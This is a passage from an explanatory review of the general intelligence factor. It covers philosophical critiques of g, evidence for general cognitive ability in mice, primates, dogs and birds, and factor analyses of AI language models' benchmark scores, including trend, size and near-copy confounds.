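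Gould's remark that the general factor is a fancier way of reporting correlations is still a fair objection to anyone who says the factor explains them. Carroll found it hard to keep to his own cautious language. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, quotes him explaining success in business by an "underlying ability", which is a claim about causes inside people.

### Whether the tests define what they measure

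Akbay complains more broadly that psychologists used circular reasoning to define intelligence, build tests of it and check those tests. The French psychologist Alfred Binet, who produced the first practical intelligence test in 1905, revised it partly by comparing its results with teachers' opinions of their pupils. Lewis Terman adapted it for American children, and in 1937 he and Maud Merrill judged their new version by its agreement with the old one. David Wechsler, who designed the best-known tests for adults, objected that agreement with an older test proves little unless the older test is valid. He also asked how school progress could validate a test meant to improve on teachers' judgement, but he then used the same kinds of evidence for his own tests.

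Some well-known facts about IQ come from how test designers choose items. Terman and Merrill removed items that were less fair to one sex than the other, so the similar averages of boys and girls are partly a product of the design. The bell curve also partly reflects the design, because a designer can produce many different distributions by choosing harder or easier items. Terman and Merrill admitted that they had to assume a bell curve to define equal units.

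Physicists also began with poor instruments. Early thermometers responded to air pressure as well as temperature, and physicists needed a better understanding of heat to separate the two. That understanding eventually let them check thermometers without relying on other thermometers. Akbay argues that intelligence research never developed such a check. School grades are a poor independent check because exams resemble the tests. Job performance is more independent, but Akbay puts its correlation with test scores at only about 0.2, or 4% of the variance. Even brain measurements are not an independent check if researchers accept them as measures of intelligence only because they correlate with IQ.

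This circularity does not explain the positive manifold, however. Discarding items that disagree with the rest does make the remaining items correlate more strongly, but a general factor also appeared in the tests Thurstone chose to separate abilities and in those Visser chose to represent Gardner's supposedly independent intelligences. Akbay's argument is a stronger objection to inferring that what the tests have in common is intelligence. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring avoided that inference by defining intelligence as whatever the tests test. His definition guarantees that the tests measure intelligence, but a high score then no longer shows that someone is intelligent in any other sense.

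### Differences between people and the workings of one person

Even if g is a real way in which people differ, it may not correspond to anything that works the same way inside each of them. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, by Borsboom and colleagues, illustrates this with races between cars, bicycles and horse-drawn carriages. Vehicles that are fast on one track will tend to be fast on the others, so their times will correlate and produce a factor we could call racing ability. A Ferrari really does have more racing ability than a carriage. But the car gets its speed from an engine, the bicycle from pedalling and the carriage from a horse, so racing ability doesn't correspond to any one mechanism that the vehicles share.

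People might likewise reach the same level of g in different ways. One person may remember more of a puzzle at once, while another has a better strategy and so needs to remember less. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and colleagues simulated an extreme case, in which each person's scores varied over time according to a different structure, with up to four factors. A single factor was still enough to describe the differences between the simulated people. This can happen because correlations between people depend partly on each person's average level, and the pattern of someone's ups and downs does not determine that average.

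Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also imagine Albert Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in mind, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. They point out that intelligence is not one of the steps. This is not decisive, because a description of how an engine burns fuel can leave out horsepower, even though a more powerful engine will pull a heavier load.

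A better test is to ask what would happen if the property changed. If Einstein put on platform shoes, he could reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Height therefore has the same effect whether we compare two people or change one. Nobody has shown this for g. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued in 2015 that if a factor is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom had earlier defended a weaker claim, that differences in g may cause differences in scores even if g does nothing inside any one person. In a reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with making clear how strong the assumptions of such models are.

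Conversely, an ability that everyone has to the same degree does not contribute to g, like the identical engines in the hundred cars. In *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggests*, Penke, Borsboom and colleagues distinguish the search for human universals from the study of variation around them. Factor analysis belongs to the study of variation. Learning a first language is a universal, and Borsboom and Dolan note that we can observe it in any healthy infant without comparing people.

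An ability that everyone has may not produce a general factor until a few people who lack it take the tests. Suppose that everyone can understand the instructions, that scores on each test average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and that the tests do not correlate, so there is no general factor. If one person in every hundred is replaced by someone who cannot understand the instructions and scores zero on everything, every pair of tests will correlate at about 0.31, and a general factor will appear. The other 99 people have not changed, and they needed the ability to understand the instructions just as much before.

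### Whether intelligence is a natural kind

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it marks a real division in nature. Gold is the usual example. All gold atoms have 79 protons, which explains why gold behaves the same way everywhere. "Things that weigh more than a kilogram" is a clear category but not a natural kind, because its members have little else in common.

In *A Philosophical Analysis of General Intelligence*, Serpico (2018) criticizes the view that IQ tests measure a single, highly heritable ability. As part of that critique, he examines whether intelligence is a natural kind. He considers essentialism, on which members of a kind share a defining feature, as gold atoms do, and the looser homeostatic property cluster account, on which they share a group of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. Biological species are a common example of such clusters, since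 no single trait defines a tiger, but inheritance and interbreeding keep tigers alike.

If a natural kind needs a single defining feature, intelligence is one only if there is something like a general ability. If a cluster of features is enough, mutualism might make intelligence a natural kind without a general ability, because abilities that help each other grow would tend to occur together for a reason. So someone can reject a general ability and still think that "intelligence" names more than an arbitrary list of abilities.

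In *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, Godman and Bellander argue that factors of this sort are good candidates for scientific kinds if a kind only has to support classification and prediction, but poor candidates if a psychological kind has to be something about individual persons. Most of the evidence for these factors comes from comparing people with each other.

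A chess rating predicts a player's results well, but it doesn't show how the player chooses moves. One player may depend on memorised openings and another on intuition. *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* describes a study in which experts and weaker players showed activity in different brain areas after a computer opponent's move. "Players rated 2000" is a useful category for a tournament organiser but a poor one for someone studying how people choose moves. Likewise, "people with an IQ of 120" may be a useful category for predicting how well people do but a poor one for studying how they think.

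### What realism would need

Realism about g allows it to have many causes. Sunlight, friction and a flame can all raise the temperature of a cup of water, and the effects of a given temperature don't depend on the source of the heat. In the same way, thousands of genes, an illness and a good school could all affect g. But for g to be a general ability, they would have to affect test scores by changing one property.

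Researchers would need a way to identify that property without using test scores, as physicists can now identify temperature without relying on any particular thermometer. Among people with the same amount of the property, test scores should no longer correlate, apart from the extra correlations within groups such as verbal tests. It should also be the same property in different people. Otherwise, g might be real only in the way that racing ability is.

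The most demanding requirement is that changing the property within a person should change their test scores in proportion to the tests' loadings on g. If three tests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, raising the property by half a standard deviation of g should raise the scores by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. One treatment that produced this pattern would not be enough evidence, because it might have improved many separate processes at once. That explanation would be much less likely if a drug, better sleep and a change in diet all produced the same pattern whenever they changed the property by the same amount.

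So far, no biological measure meets these requirements. Akbay notes that people with the same IQ can differ in brain size, cortical thickness and patterns of brain activity. In one study, mathematically able men showed more brain activity than other men while solving mathematics problems, but ability and brain activity were not significantly related in women.

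## Studies of animals

Researchers can look for something like g in animals in two ways. They can test many members of one species and check whether those that do well at one task also do well at others, or they can compare species and check whether some do better than others at everything. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, use g for a general factor within a species and G for one between species.

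A general factor across species (G) and one within a species (g) can each exist without the other. If every chimpanzee were better than every macaque at every task, but chimpanzees that were good at one task were no more likely than other chimpanzees to be good at another, there would be G without g. If some animals in every species were more alert than others, but each species had its own specialities, g could exist even though G did not.

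### General learning ability in mice

Most of the detailed work within one species has used mice. Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003), in *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice*, gave 56 mice five learning tasks that made different demands on their senses and movements. The mice had to learn which signal came before a shock, which action to avoid, how to get through a maze, which odour to choose and how to find their way in a pool. Scores on all five tasks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation in scores. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* explains that the group chose a genetically varied strain because correlations are hard to detect in animals that hardly differ.

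In other mouse studies, the factor usually accounts for 30 to 40% of the variance, and Burkart and colleagues note that this is similar to the human figure. But the two figures are not really comparable. Animal researchers usually calculate the factor as a first principal component, and its share of the variance depends on the number of tasks. If k tasks all correlate with each other at r, the share is

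(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

A share of 38% requires an average correlation of only about 0.23 with five tasks, but about 0.36 with 42 tests, the number in the Minnesota twin study. Even five unrelated tasks would give a share of 20%, and chance correlations in a sample of 56 mice would typically raise it to more than a quarter.

Studying mice lets experimenters check what explains the general factor. For example, bold or energetic animals might do well on every task without learning faster. In a 2006 study that Burkart and colleagues describe, Matzel's group took 21 other measurements from 43 mice. The general factor was unrelated to the animals' overall activity, their senses and coordination, or direct measures of fear, but it correlated with how much they explored. Drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning, so boldness alone does not seem to explain the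 factor.

The same research group found that mice with high general scores were also better at two kinds of reasoning: finding an efficient way to search a complex maze, and working out the meaning of a new item by elimination. In another experiment, with 29 mice, training working memory improved performance across the learning tasks, mainly by making the animals better at ignoring distractions. Comparable training in people rarely has such broad effects. If the result is right, it suggests that many mouse tasks depend on attention, which would fit both process overlap theory and a general ability. But the sample was small, and most of this evidence comes from one laboratory using versions of the same set of tasks.

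### Chimpanzees, dogs and birds

The evidence from chimpanzees depends partly on how researchers analyse it. Esther Herrmann and colleagues designed 16 tasks, some about objects and others about social situations, and gave them to 106 chimpanzees and 105 young children. When they analysed the differences between individuals in 2010, they found two factors in the chimpanzees and three in the children, but no general factor in either. In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and found a general factor. They estimated its heritability at 53%, and the results remained stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later.

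Burkart and colleagues point out that Hopkins's data also seem to lack a general factor if one rotates the axes, as Thurstone did. Herrmann's analysis is weak evidence against g in chimpanzees in particular, because it did not find g in children either. But the factor in Hopkins's data is not very broad. Its loadings ranged from about 0.05 to 0.61, so it accounted for at most 37% of the variance on any task and almost none on some.

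Differences in age can also create a general factor. In a study of 30 rhesus macaques, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance on six tasks. The animals ranged from young adults to monkeys over 29 years old, and scores on the factor fell with age, so the factor probably partly reflects ageing.

A 2016 study of 68 border collies found a general factor that explained 17% of the variance, although four of the six tasks involved finding a way around a barrier. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* also reports a common factor in dogs, above several narrower abilities. Dogs that scored high on this factor tended to explore more and to be more interested in new things. Curious dogs may learn more over their lives, or they may be more willing to take part in the tests. The paper therefore treats the factor as only a statistical construct until there is more evidence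 of what it measures.

Studies of birds are often very small. In one, a single factor accounted for 34% of the variance among 16 New Zealand robins on six tasks, but six unrelated tasks would typically give about 30% in a sample of that size. Finding that all the tasks load in the same direction is more informative, because that would happen by chance in only one of 32 such studies. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, add a species that is useful for comparison, because researchers often give pigeons the same kinds of task as people and other primates. Not every species shows the pattern, however. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* found no significant correlations between tasks in wild mice of that species.

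### Why the correlations are weaker than in people

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, avoided the problems of factor analysis by averaging 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Two tasks with that correlation share only about 3% of their variance, compared with 20 to 25% for typical human abilities. Poirier and colleagues consider this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals.

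Unreliable tests could explain why the average correlation is low. Small samples do not explain it, though they make each correlation less certain. An animal may be hungry on one day and distracted on another, and researchers often measure each ability with a single task. If two abilities correlate at 0.45 but only 40% of the variance in each test's scores is repeatable, the scores will correlate at only 0.18. People's scores also correlate weakly when the tests are short. The average correlation in UK Biobank is 0.23, which is within the range that Poirier and colleagues give for animals.

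Even tasks meant to measure the same ability often correlate poorly in animals. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues found no clear pattern of correlations among different tests of inhibitory control, such as not reaching straight for food behind a barrier. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* found mostly weak correlations even between similar colour-learning tasks in pheasants. If two tests of one ability barely correlate, a weak correlation between tests of different abilities is poor evidence of how those abilities are related.

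Other problems can make the correlations too high. For example, animals that are afraid of the apparatus may fail every task. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, raises the possibility that many supposedly different tasks measure the same simple process of learning which choice leads to food. A general factor would then reflect the similarity of the tasks rather than a general ability in the animals.

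Several commentators on the review by Burkart and colleagues objected to inferring anything about minds from such factors. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait that could evolve. Arden and Zietsch likewise deny that positive correlations are evidence of a general ability. Burkart and colleagues agree that a factor needs support from other evidence. They think rodent studies increasingly provide this evidence by linking g to reasoning and attention, but that primate and bird studies have provided very little.

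### Whether some species do better at everything

To compare species fairly, researchers have to separate ability from eyesight, dexterity and interest in the reward. *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined many experiments on primates to try to separate these. The researchers reasoned that no single quirk of testing would favour the same animals in every experiment. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, including freeing food from a bent wire, choosing the odd one out of three objects and remembering where food was hidden. They compared animals only if they had faced nearly identical procedures, which gave them 30 rankings of 24 genera (groups of closely related species, such as the macaques).

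Their model treated a genus's performance in each procedure as

performance = general ability + advantage on that kind of problem + error

Deaner and colleagues found no significant advantages for particular genera on particular kinds of problem. Their model, which gave each genus a single number, correctly predicted 194 of 229 comparisons between pairs of genera, or 85%. Random guessing would get half of them right. This test favored the model, because they had estimated the numbers from the same comparisons.

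The great apes did significantly better than every other group. No other differences between the groups were significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the evidence for a finely graded scale is much weaker than the 85% suggests. Some of the rankings also depended on very few animals. One memory experiment included only one orangutan, one chimpanzee and one gorilla, each representing its whole genus. The orangutan did best, but the gorilla, which was young, could not remember for as long as the average macaque. The overall result still held when the researchers counted each animal only once.

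All nine kinds of problem were visual, and none was social. Lemurs and their relatives did worst on average, but they have poorer eyesight than monkeys, and nobody knew whether they would do better on problems that used smells. Deaner and colleagues also acknowledge that the apes may have several separate abilities that evolved together. The researchers reject the old idea that species form a ladder leading up to humans.

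In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used published reports of behaviour instead of test scores. For 62 primate species, they counted reports of innovation, tool use, learning from others, deception and getting at hidden or protected food. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance between species, and it correlated with brain size and with the general abilities that Deaner and colleagues had estimated. The agreement between the two studies is better evidence for G than either alone, because a flaw in laboratory tests would not normally affect reports of what animals do in the wild.

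### Counting behaviour and shared ancestry

Counts of reported behaviour depend on the observers as well as the animals. Scientists have spent far more time observing chimpanzees than most other primates, so they have had more chances to see chimpanzees do something clever. They may also be more willing to describe a chimpanzee's behaviour as deception than another primate's. Correcting for the amount of research on each species accounts for the extra observation but not for this difference in interpretation. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) defends the counts, partly because birds and mammals that innovate more often tend to cope better with changes in their environment.

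A few unusual animals can also produce most of the correlation. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of recorded tool use by non-human primates. Their rates remain two to five standard deviations above average after correction for research effort. If two kinds of behaviour are unrelated across 57 genera, and three more genera are four standard deviations above the average of the others on both, the behaviours will correlate at about 0.43 across all 60. That correlation would come from the three exceptional genera, so it would not show that one ability accounts for the differences among the rest.

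Related species are not independent pieces of evidence. Chimpanzees and bonobos both use tools and learn from one another, but they may have inherited both habits from one ancestor, so counting them separately may count the same evidence twice. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, used methods that allow for shared ancestry and still found a factor that accounted for about 62% of the variance. The behaviours with the highest loadings on this factor also seemed to have evolved fastest. However, Fernandes and colleagues used largely the same counts of behaviour as Reader and colleagues, so any bias in those counts would affect both studies.

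Studies that give the same tasks to individuals of several species have found less support for a general factor. *A Modular Mind* analysed individual results from 99 animals of seven primate species and found that differences depended on the kind of task. It also describes a study in which long-tailed macaques and olive baboons differed only in particular areas. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are too noisy to show G, especially when the species are similar in general ability. If so, the evidence for G comes mostly from comparisons between very different primates, such as apes and lemurs.

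### Specialised memory

Some animals are exceptionally good at one thing. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later. In 1995, Deborah Olson and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three kinds of jay that depend less on stored seeds. The nutcrackers were best at remembering locations on a screen, but not at remembering colours. Burkart and colleagues describe such memory as a specialised adaptation that usually does not help with other problems.

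The evidence for a special memory in chimpanzees is weaker. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares. Chimpanzees and university students had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. When the numerals appeared for only about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the students.

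But Ayumu had practised far more than the students, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns showed that two people could match his accuracy after practising the task. Ayumu also did better than the other chimpanzees, including his mother. His performance shows that a chimpanzee can become extremely good at this task, but not that chimpanzees in general have better short-term memories than people.

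### Young children and great apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared the average scores of children aged about two and a half with those of 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and cause and effect, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places. The social tasks involved communicating, learning from a demonstration and understanding what another individual was trying to do. These are the approximate percentages of correct responses:

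| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33–36% |

The social comparison may have favoured the children, because the experimenters were human and the apes had to interpret another species. The chimpanzees were about ten years old on average and were compared with children, so the results do not show that adult humans and chimpanzees are equally good at physical problems. A separate argument about whether human intelligence is general is based on what human adults achieve.

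Even so, the pattern is hard to explain by a single quantity that children have more of. If that quantity helped with both kinds of task, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. Those tasks could reveal differences between species, because the chimpanzees did better on them than the orangutans. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills, which develop early and let children learn from the people around them. Those skills could later improve children's physical reasoning, so a specialised advantage in a two-year-old might become a much broader one in an adult.

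Other species complicate the ranking further. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that young ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on a similar battery of tests, except on the spatial tasks. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) criticise judging animals by how closely their abilities resemble those of humans, and assuming that abilities cluster in other species as they do in people. A battery would favour nutcrackers if many of its tests measured memory for buried food, or children if many measured communication.

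An average over a chosen set of tasks always ranks species. In Herrmann's battery, any average that gives some weight to both physical and social tasks would put children above chimpanzees. It would also put chimpanzees above orangutans, provided that the small difference between the apes' social scores does not outweigh the difference between their physical scores. But when two species are each better at a different task, their order depends on how much each task counts, and some pairs of minds may be incomparable.

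## Correlations among the scores of AI models

Animal studies usually involve few subjects, which may be hungry, frightened or distracted. AI models don't have these problems. There are thousands of them, and each can answer thousands of questions without tiring. Researchers have therefore applied Spearman's method to AI models, using benchmarks as the tests, to see whether models that score well on one benchmark also score well on others.

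Most of these studies use large language models, which companies train to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The models differ in their training and in their size, which is usually measured by the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts).

Correlations among AI models' benchmark scores are calculated the same way as correlations among people's test scores, but they depend heavily on which models are in the sample. Psychologists can try to recruit a representative group of adults, but nobody can do the same for AI models, because the only ones available are those that companies and hobbyists chose to release.

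### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and predicting text, accounted for 82% of the variance. However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on predicting text (−0.50), so the same training may improve one ability and harm another.

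Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are well above those for people, whose abilities correlate at roughly 0.45 to 0.50.

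This doesn't show that the models were more general than people. Nine of the 12 tests took their questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. Six of the tests had more than 500 questions each, far more than people could answer without tiring. Using more questions reduces measurement error, which raises correlations. Among the other six tests, which had 29 to 53 questions each, the average correlation was 0.63.

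Some of the correlations may also arise because some models could handle this kind of exam and others could not. Scores on the two history tests correlated at 0.97. Each test had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, and the distributions suggest two peaks, with some models doing well and others close to guessing. A group that fails every test can produce a strong general factor by itself, as with the people who could not understand the instructions.

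Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor measured intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Szodorai had argued for achievement, because similar questions may have appeared many times in a language model's training data. The correlations cannot show which is right. If some pupils attend far more lessons than others, their marks in different subjects will correlate even if they are all equally able to learn.

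### One factor or several

Newer models produce the same pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 entries from a July 2026 leaderboard with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. Some of these entries were the same model with different settings, such as how much it reasons before answering.

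The number of further factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than we would expect from random data of the same size, and found just one. According to Zhu, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. It used a looser rule, which keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single average benchmark. Even random scores for that many models and benchmarks would typically produce more than a dozen factors that large.

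Zhu also tested whether several factors predict scores better than one number does. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments or multi-step tasks on a computer. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A model's average score on those 11 accounted for about 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for about 81%. Using three factors improved predictions for the other benchmarks by a similar amount. A single number did better with some other prediction methods, but those were less accurate overall. A single number therefore captures most of the differences between these models, but probably not quite all.

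In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how more than 4,000 models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but size had little reliable effect on most of the separate factors. The main exception was a benchmark of academic knowledge, on which larger models had an additional advantage.

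### How progress alone can produce a general factor

Later models tend to be better at nearly everything, and this can produce a positive manifold even if the abilities have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a company releases one model a year and tests it on coding, law and interpreting images. The typical score on each benchmark rises by 20 points a year, but each model is better or worse than that in particular areas:

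| Year | Typical score | Coding | Law | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 30 | 16 | 10 |
| 2023 | 40 | 30 | 52 | 50 |
| 2024 | 60 | 50 | 48 | 70 |
| 2025 | 80 | 90 | 84 | 70 |

Law correlates with both coding and images at 0.85, and coding correlates with images at 0.67. The first principal component accounts for 86% of the variance, more than in most of the real studies.

To remove the trend, we subtract each year's typical score. That leaves +10, −10, −10 and +10 for coding, −4, +12, −12 and +4 for law, and −10, +10, +10 and −10 for images. Law now has no correlation with coding or images, and coding and images correlate at −1, so a model that is good at coding for its year is bad at images for its year. The company may have worked on the three skills separately and spent more on all of them each year.

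In real data, removing the trend weakens the general factor without eliminating it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed it from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and all ten correlations stayed positive. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

When Zhu made a similar adjustment to the July 2026 scores, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33. The adjustment may also remove too much, because some of the improvement over time could come from a real general ability that developers have learned to increase.

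### Size, shared data and near-copies

Adjusting for release dates does not account for other differences that affect many scores at once. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the small one will usually do worse on most benchmarks.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 kinds of task, such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and following a chain of logic. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 before adjusting for model size and 0.48 after, so models of the same size still tended to be good or bad at many tasks together.

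Kearns concluded that the general factor was mainly a stand-in for the size of the AI models. In the standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In a new model that included size and rescaled the scores, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version that rescaled the scores without including size gave almost the same result, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size.

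Even if size explained the whole factor, we would still need to know what a larger model gains. It might improve at one ability used in every task, or it might acquire more separate skills, which would resemble Thomson's sampling model.

Training data can have a similar effect. Companies draw on much of the same internet text, so a model trained on more law has usually also been trained on more medicine and history. Its scores in all three will rise together even if the knowledge is separate. Companies also know which benchmarks their customers look at, and a company with enough money can work on all of them.

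Many models on public leaderboards are also near-copies of one another, because hobbyists take a free model and train it a little further, compress it or merge it with another. Ten copies of each of 50 models would give the same correlations as the original 50, but a statistical test that treated them as 500 independent models would greatly overstate the certainty of those correlations. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis with 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, removing more of the similar ones each time, and the results hardly changed. Near-copies are therefore unlikely to have created their general factor, though even the 591 models were not as independent as 591 unrelated people would be.

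### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while companies were all building larger versions of similar models, and then fell as their designs diverged. The argument rests partly on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs, analysed separately for each period:

| Period | Models | First component's share of variance |
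|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

The last period has only four models. With four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically give a first component of a little over 60%, and with three models, more than 70%. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the figures for the first and last periods. Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot confirm a second factor in the last period.

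The fall from 92% to 80% is based on more data, but it has other possible explanations. The period with the higher figure lasted about a year, roughly twice as long as the next, so general progress had more time to inflate its correlations. Later models also scored closer to the maximum on some benchmarks, and a narrower range of scores usually lowers correlations. Zhu's figure of 79%, from newer models and a wider set of benchmarks, does not suggest that the general factor has since disappeared, although it includes the effect of progress over time.

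Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component from the scores of the 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remaining scores were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs between abilities, but negative correlations are nearly unavoidable here. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary by the same amount have an average correlation of exactly −0.25.

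Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programs at 0.53. These correlations may reflect real group factors like those in human tests, but 19 models are too few to be confident about this.

### Deep and contingent explanations

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a broader range of benchmarks, including ones that involve watching videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The first component accounts for about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it have positive weights. The share is probably lower than in other studies because the benchmarks are more varied. It might have been lower still with complete data, because Epoch AI filled in missing scores using models with similar results, which partly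 assumes that scores are correlated.

The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for benchmarks of multi-step tasks, such as doing office work or operating a computer, and negative weights for some benchmarks of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The pattern matched Anthropic's known focus on coding and multi-step work.

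Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the much larger first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve every ability.

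Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. If all improvement were general, Anthropic's work on coding should have made Claude equally outstanding at advanced mathematics, and it apparently did not. Epoch AI sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, since developers would have less reason to buy data for particular industries if general improvement were enough. But that spending does not show how far the resulting skills carry over to other subjects, since training on tax law might also improve a model's reasoning about engineering.

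To tell the explanations apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that developers have not trained for, and checking whether it correlates with general capability. It should correlate strongly in the deep world but might not in the contingent world. The test is difficult, though, because outsiders don't know what was in the training data and so cannot be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may make abilities look more separate than they are.

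Haznitrama and colleagues came close to running this test. They gave ten models adapted versions of three tests psychologists use to examine particular mental functions: completing a pattern, searching boxes without repeating mistakes, and noticing that the rule for sorting cards has changed. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks, as the deep explanation would predict. But scores on the picture-based pattern puzzles correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the true value of the latter correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the results don't give either explanation much support.

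*AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creative work and found one factor that accounted for 81.5% of the variance. This shows only that scores on creative tasks correlate with each other. To support the deep explanation, those scores would also have to correlate with scores on tasks such as mathematics and coding among models of similar size and date, even if creativity is the sort of unusual ability that Epoch AI had in mind.

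An experiment would be more direct than correlating scores. A developer can train one of two identical copies of a model only on chemistry, then test both on law, coding and images. Gains in all three would point to a single general ability, whereas gains only in chemistry and closely related subjects would point to separate ones. Psychologists cannot copy people, which is one reason the evidence from human training and schooling is hard to interpret.

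Leaderboard data allow a weaker version of this comparison. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow instructions did much better on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but worse on the one specific to a benchmark of reasoning about stories, and slightly worse on the general factor. This pattern seems to depend more on how the models were set up than on anything fundamental, but the models also differed in other ways.

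The answer also affects how AI might improve. Epoch AI points out that in the contingent world, developers must pay separately for every improvement on every benchmark. Progress could still be fast and very broad for as long as they could afford it, but improving one skill would do little to improve others.

### Uneven abilities

Models can still differ greatly even when their scores share a strong general factor. Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into one index. In a passage quoted in *Frontier Lag* (2026), it warns that narrow models may score low on the index "despite being very capable within their domain".

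Models with the same index score can differ on practical work, even if the general factor is very strong. Suppose that scores on a set of work tasks correlate with the index at 0.9 and have a standard deviation of 20 points across models. Two models with the same index score would typically differ by about 12 points on the work tasks, which could matter a lot when choosing between them.

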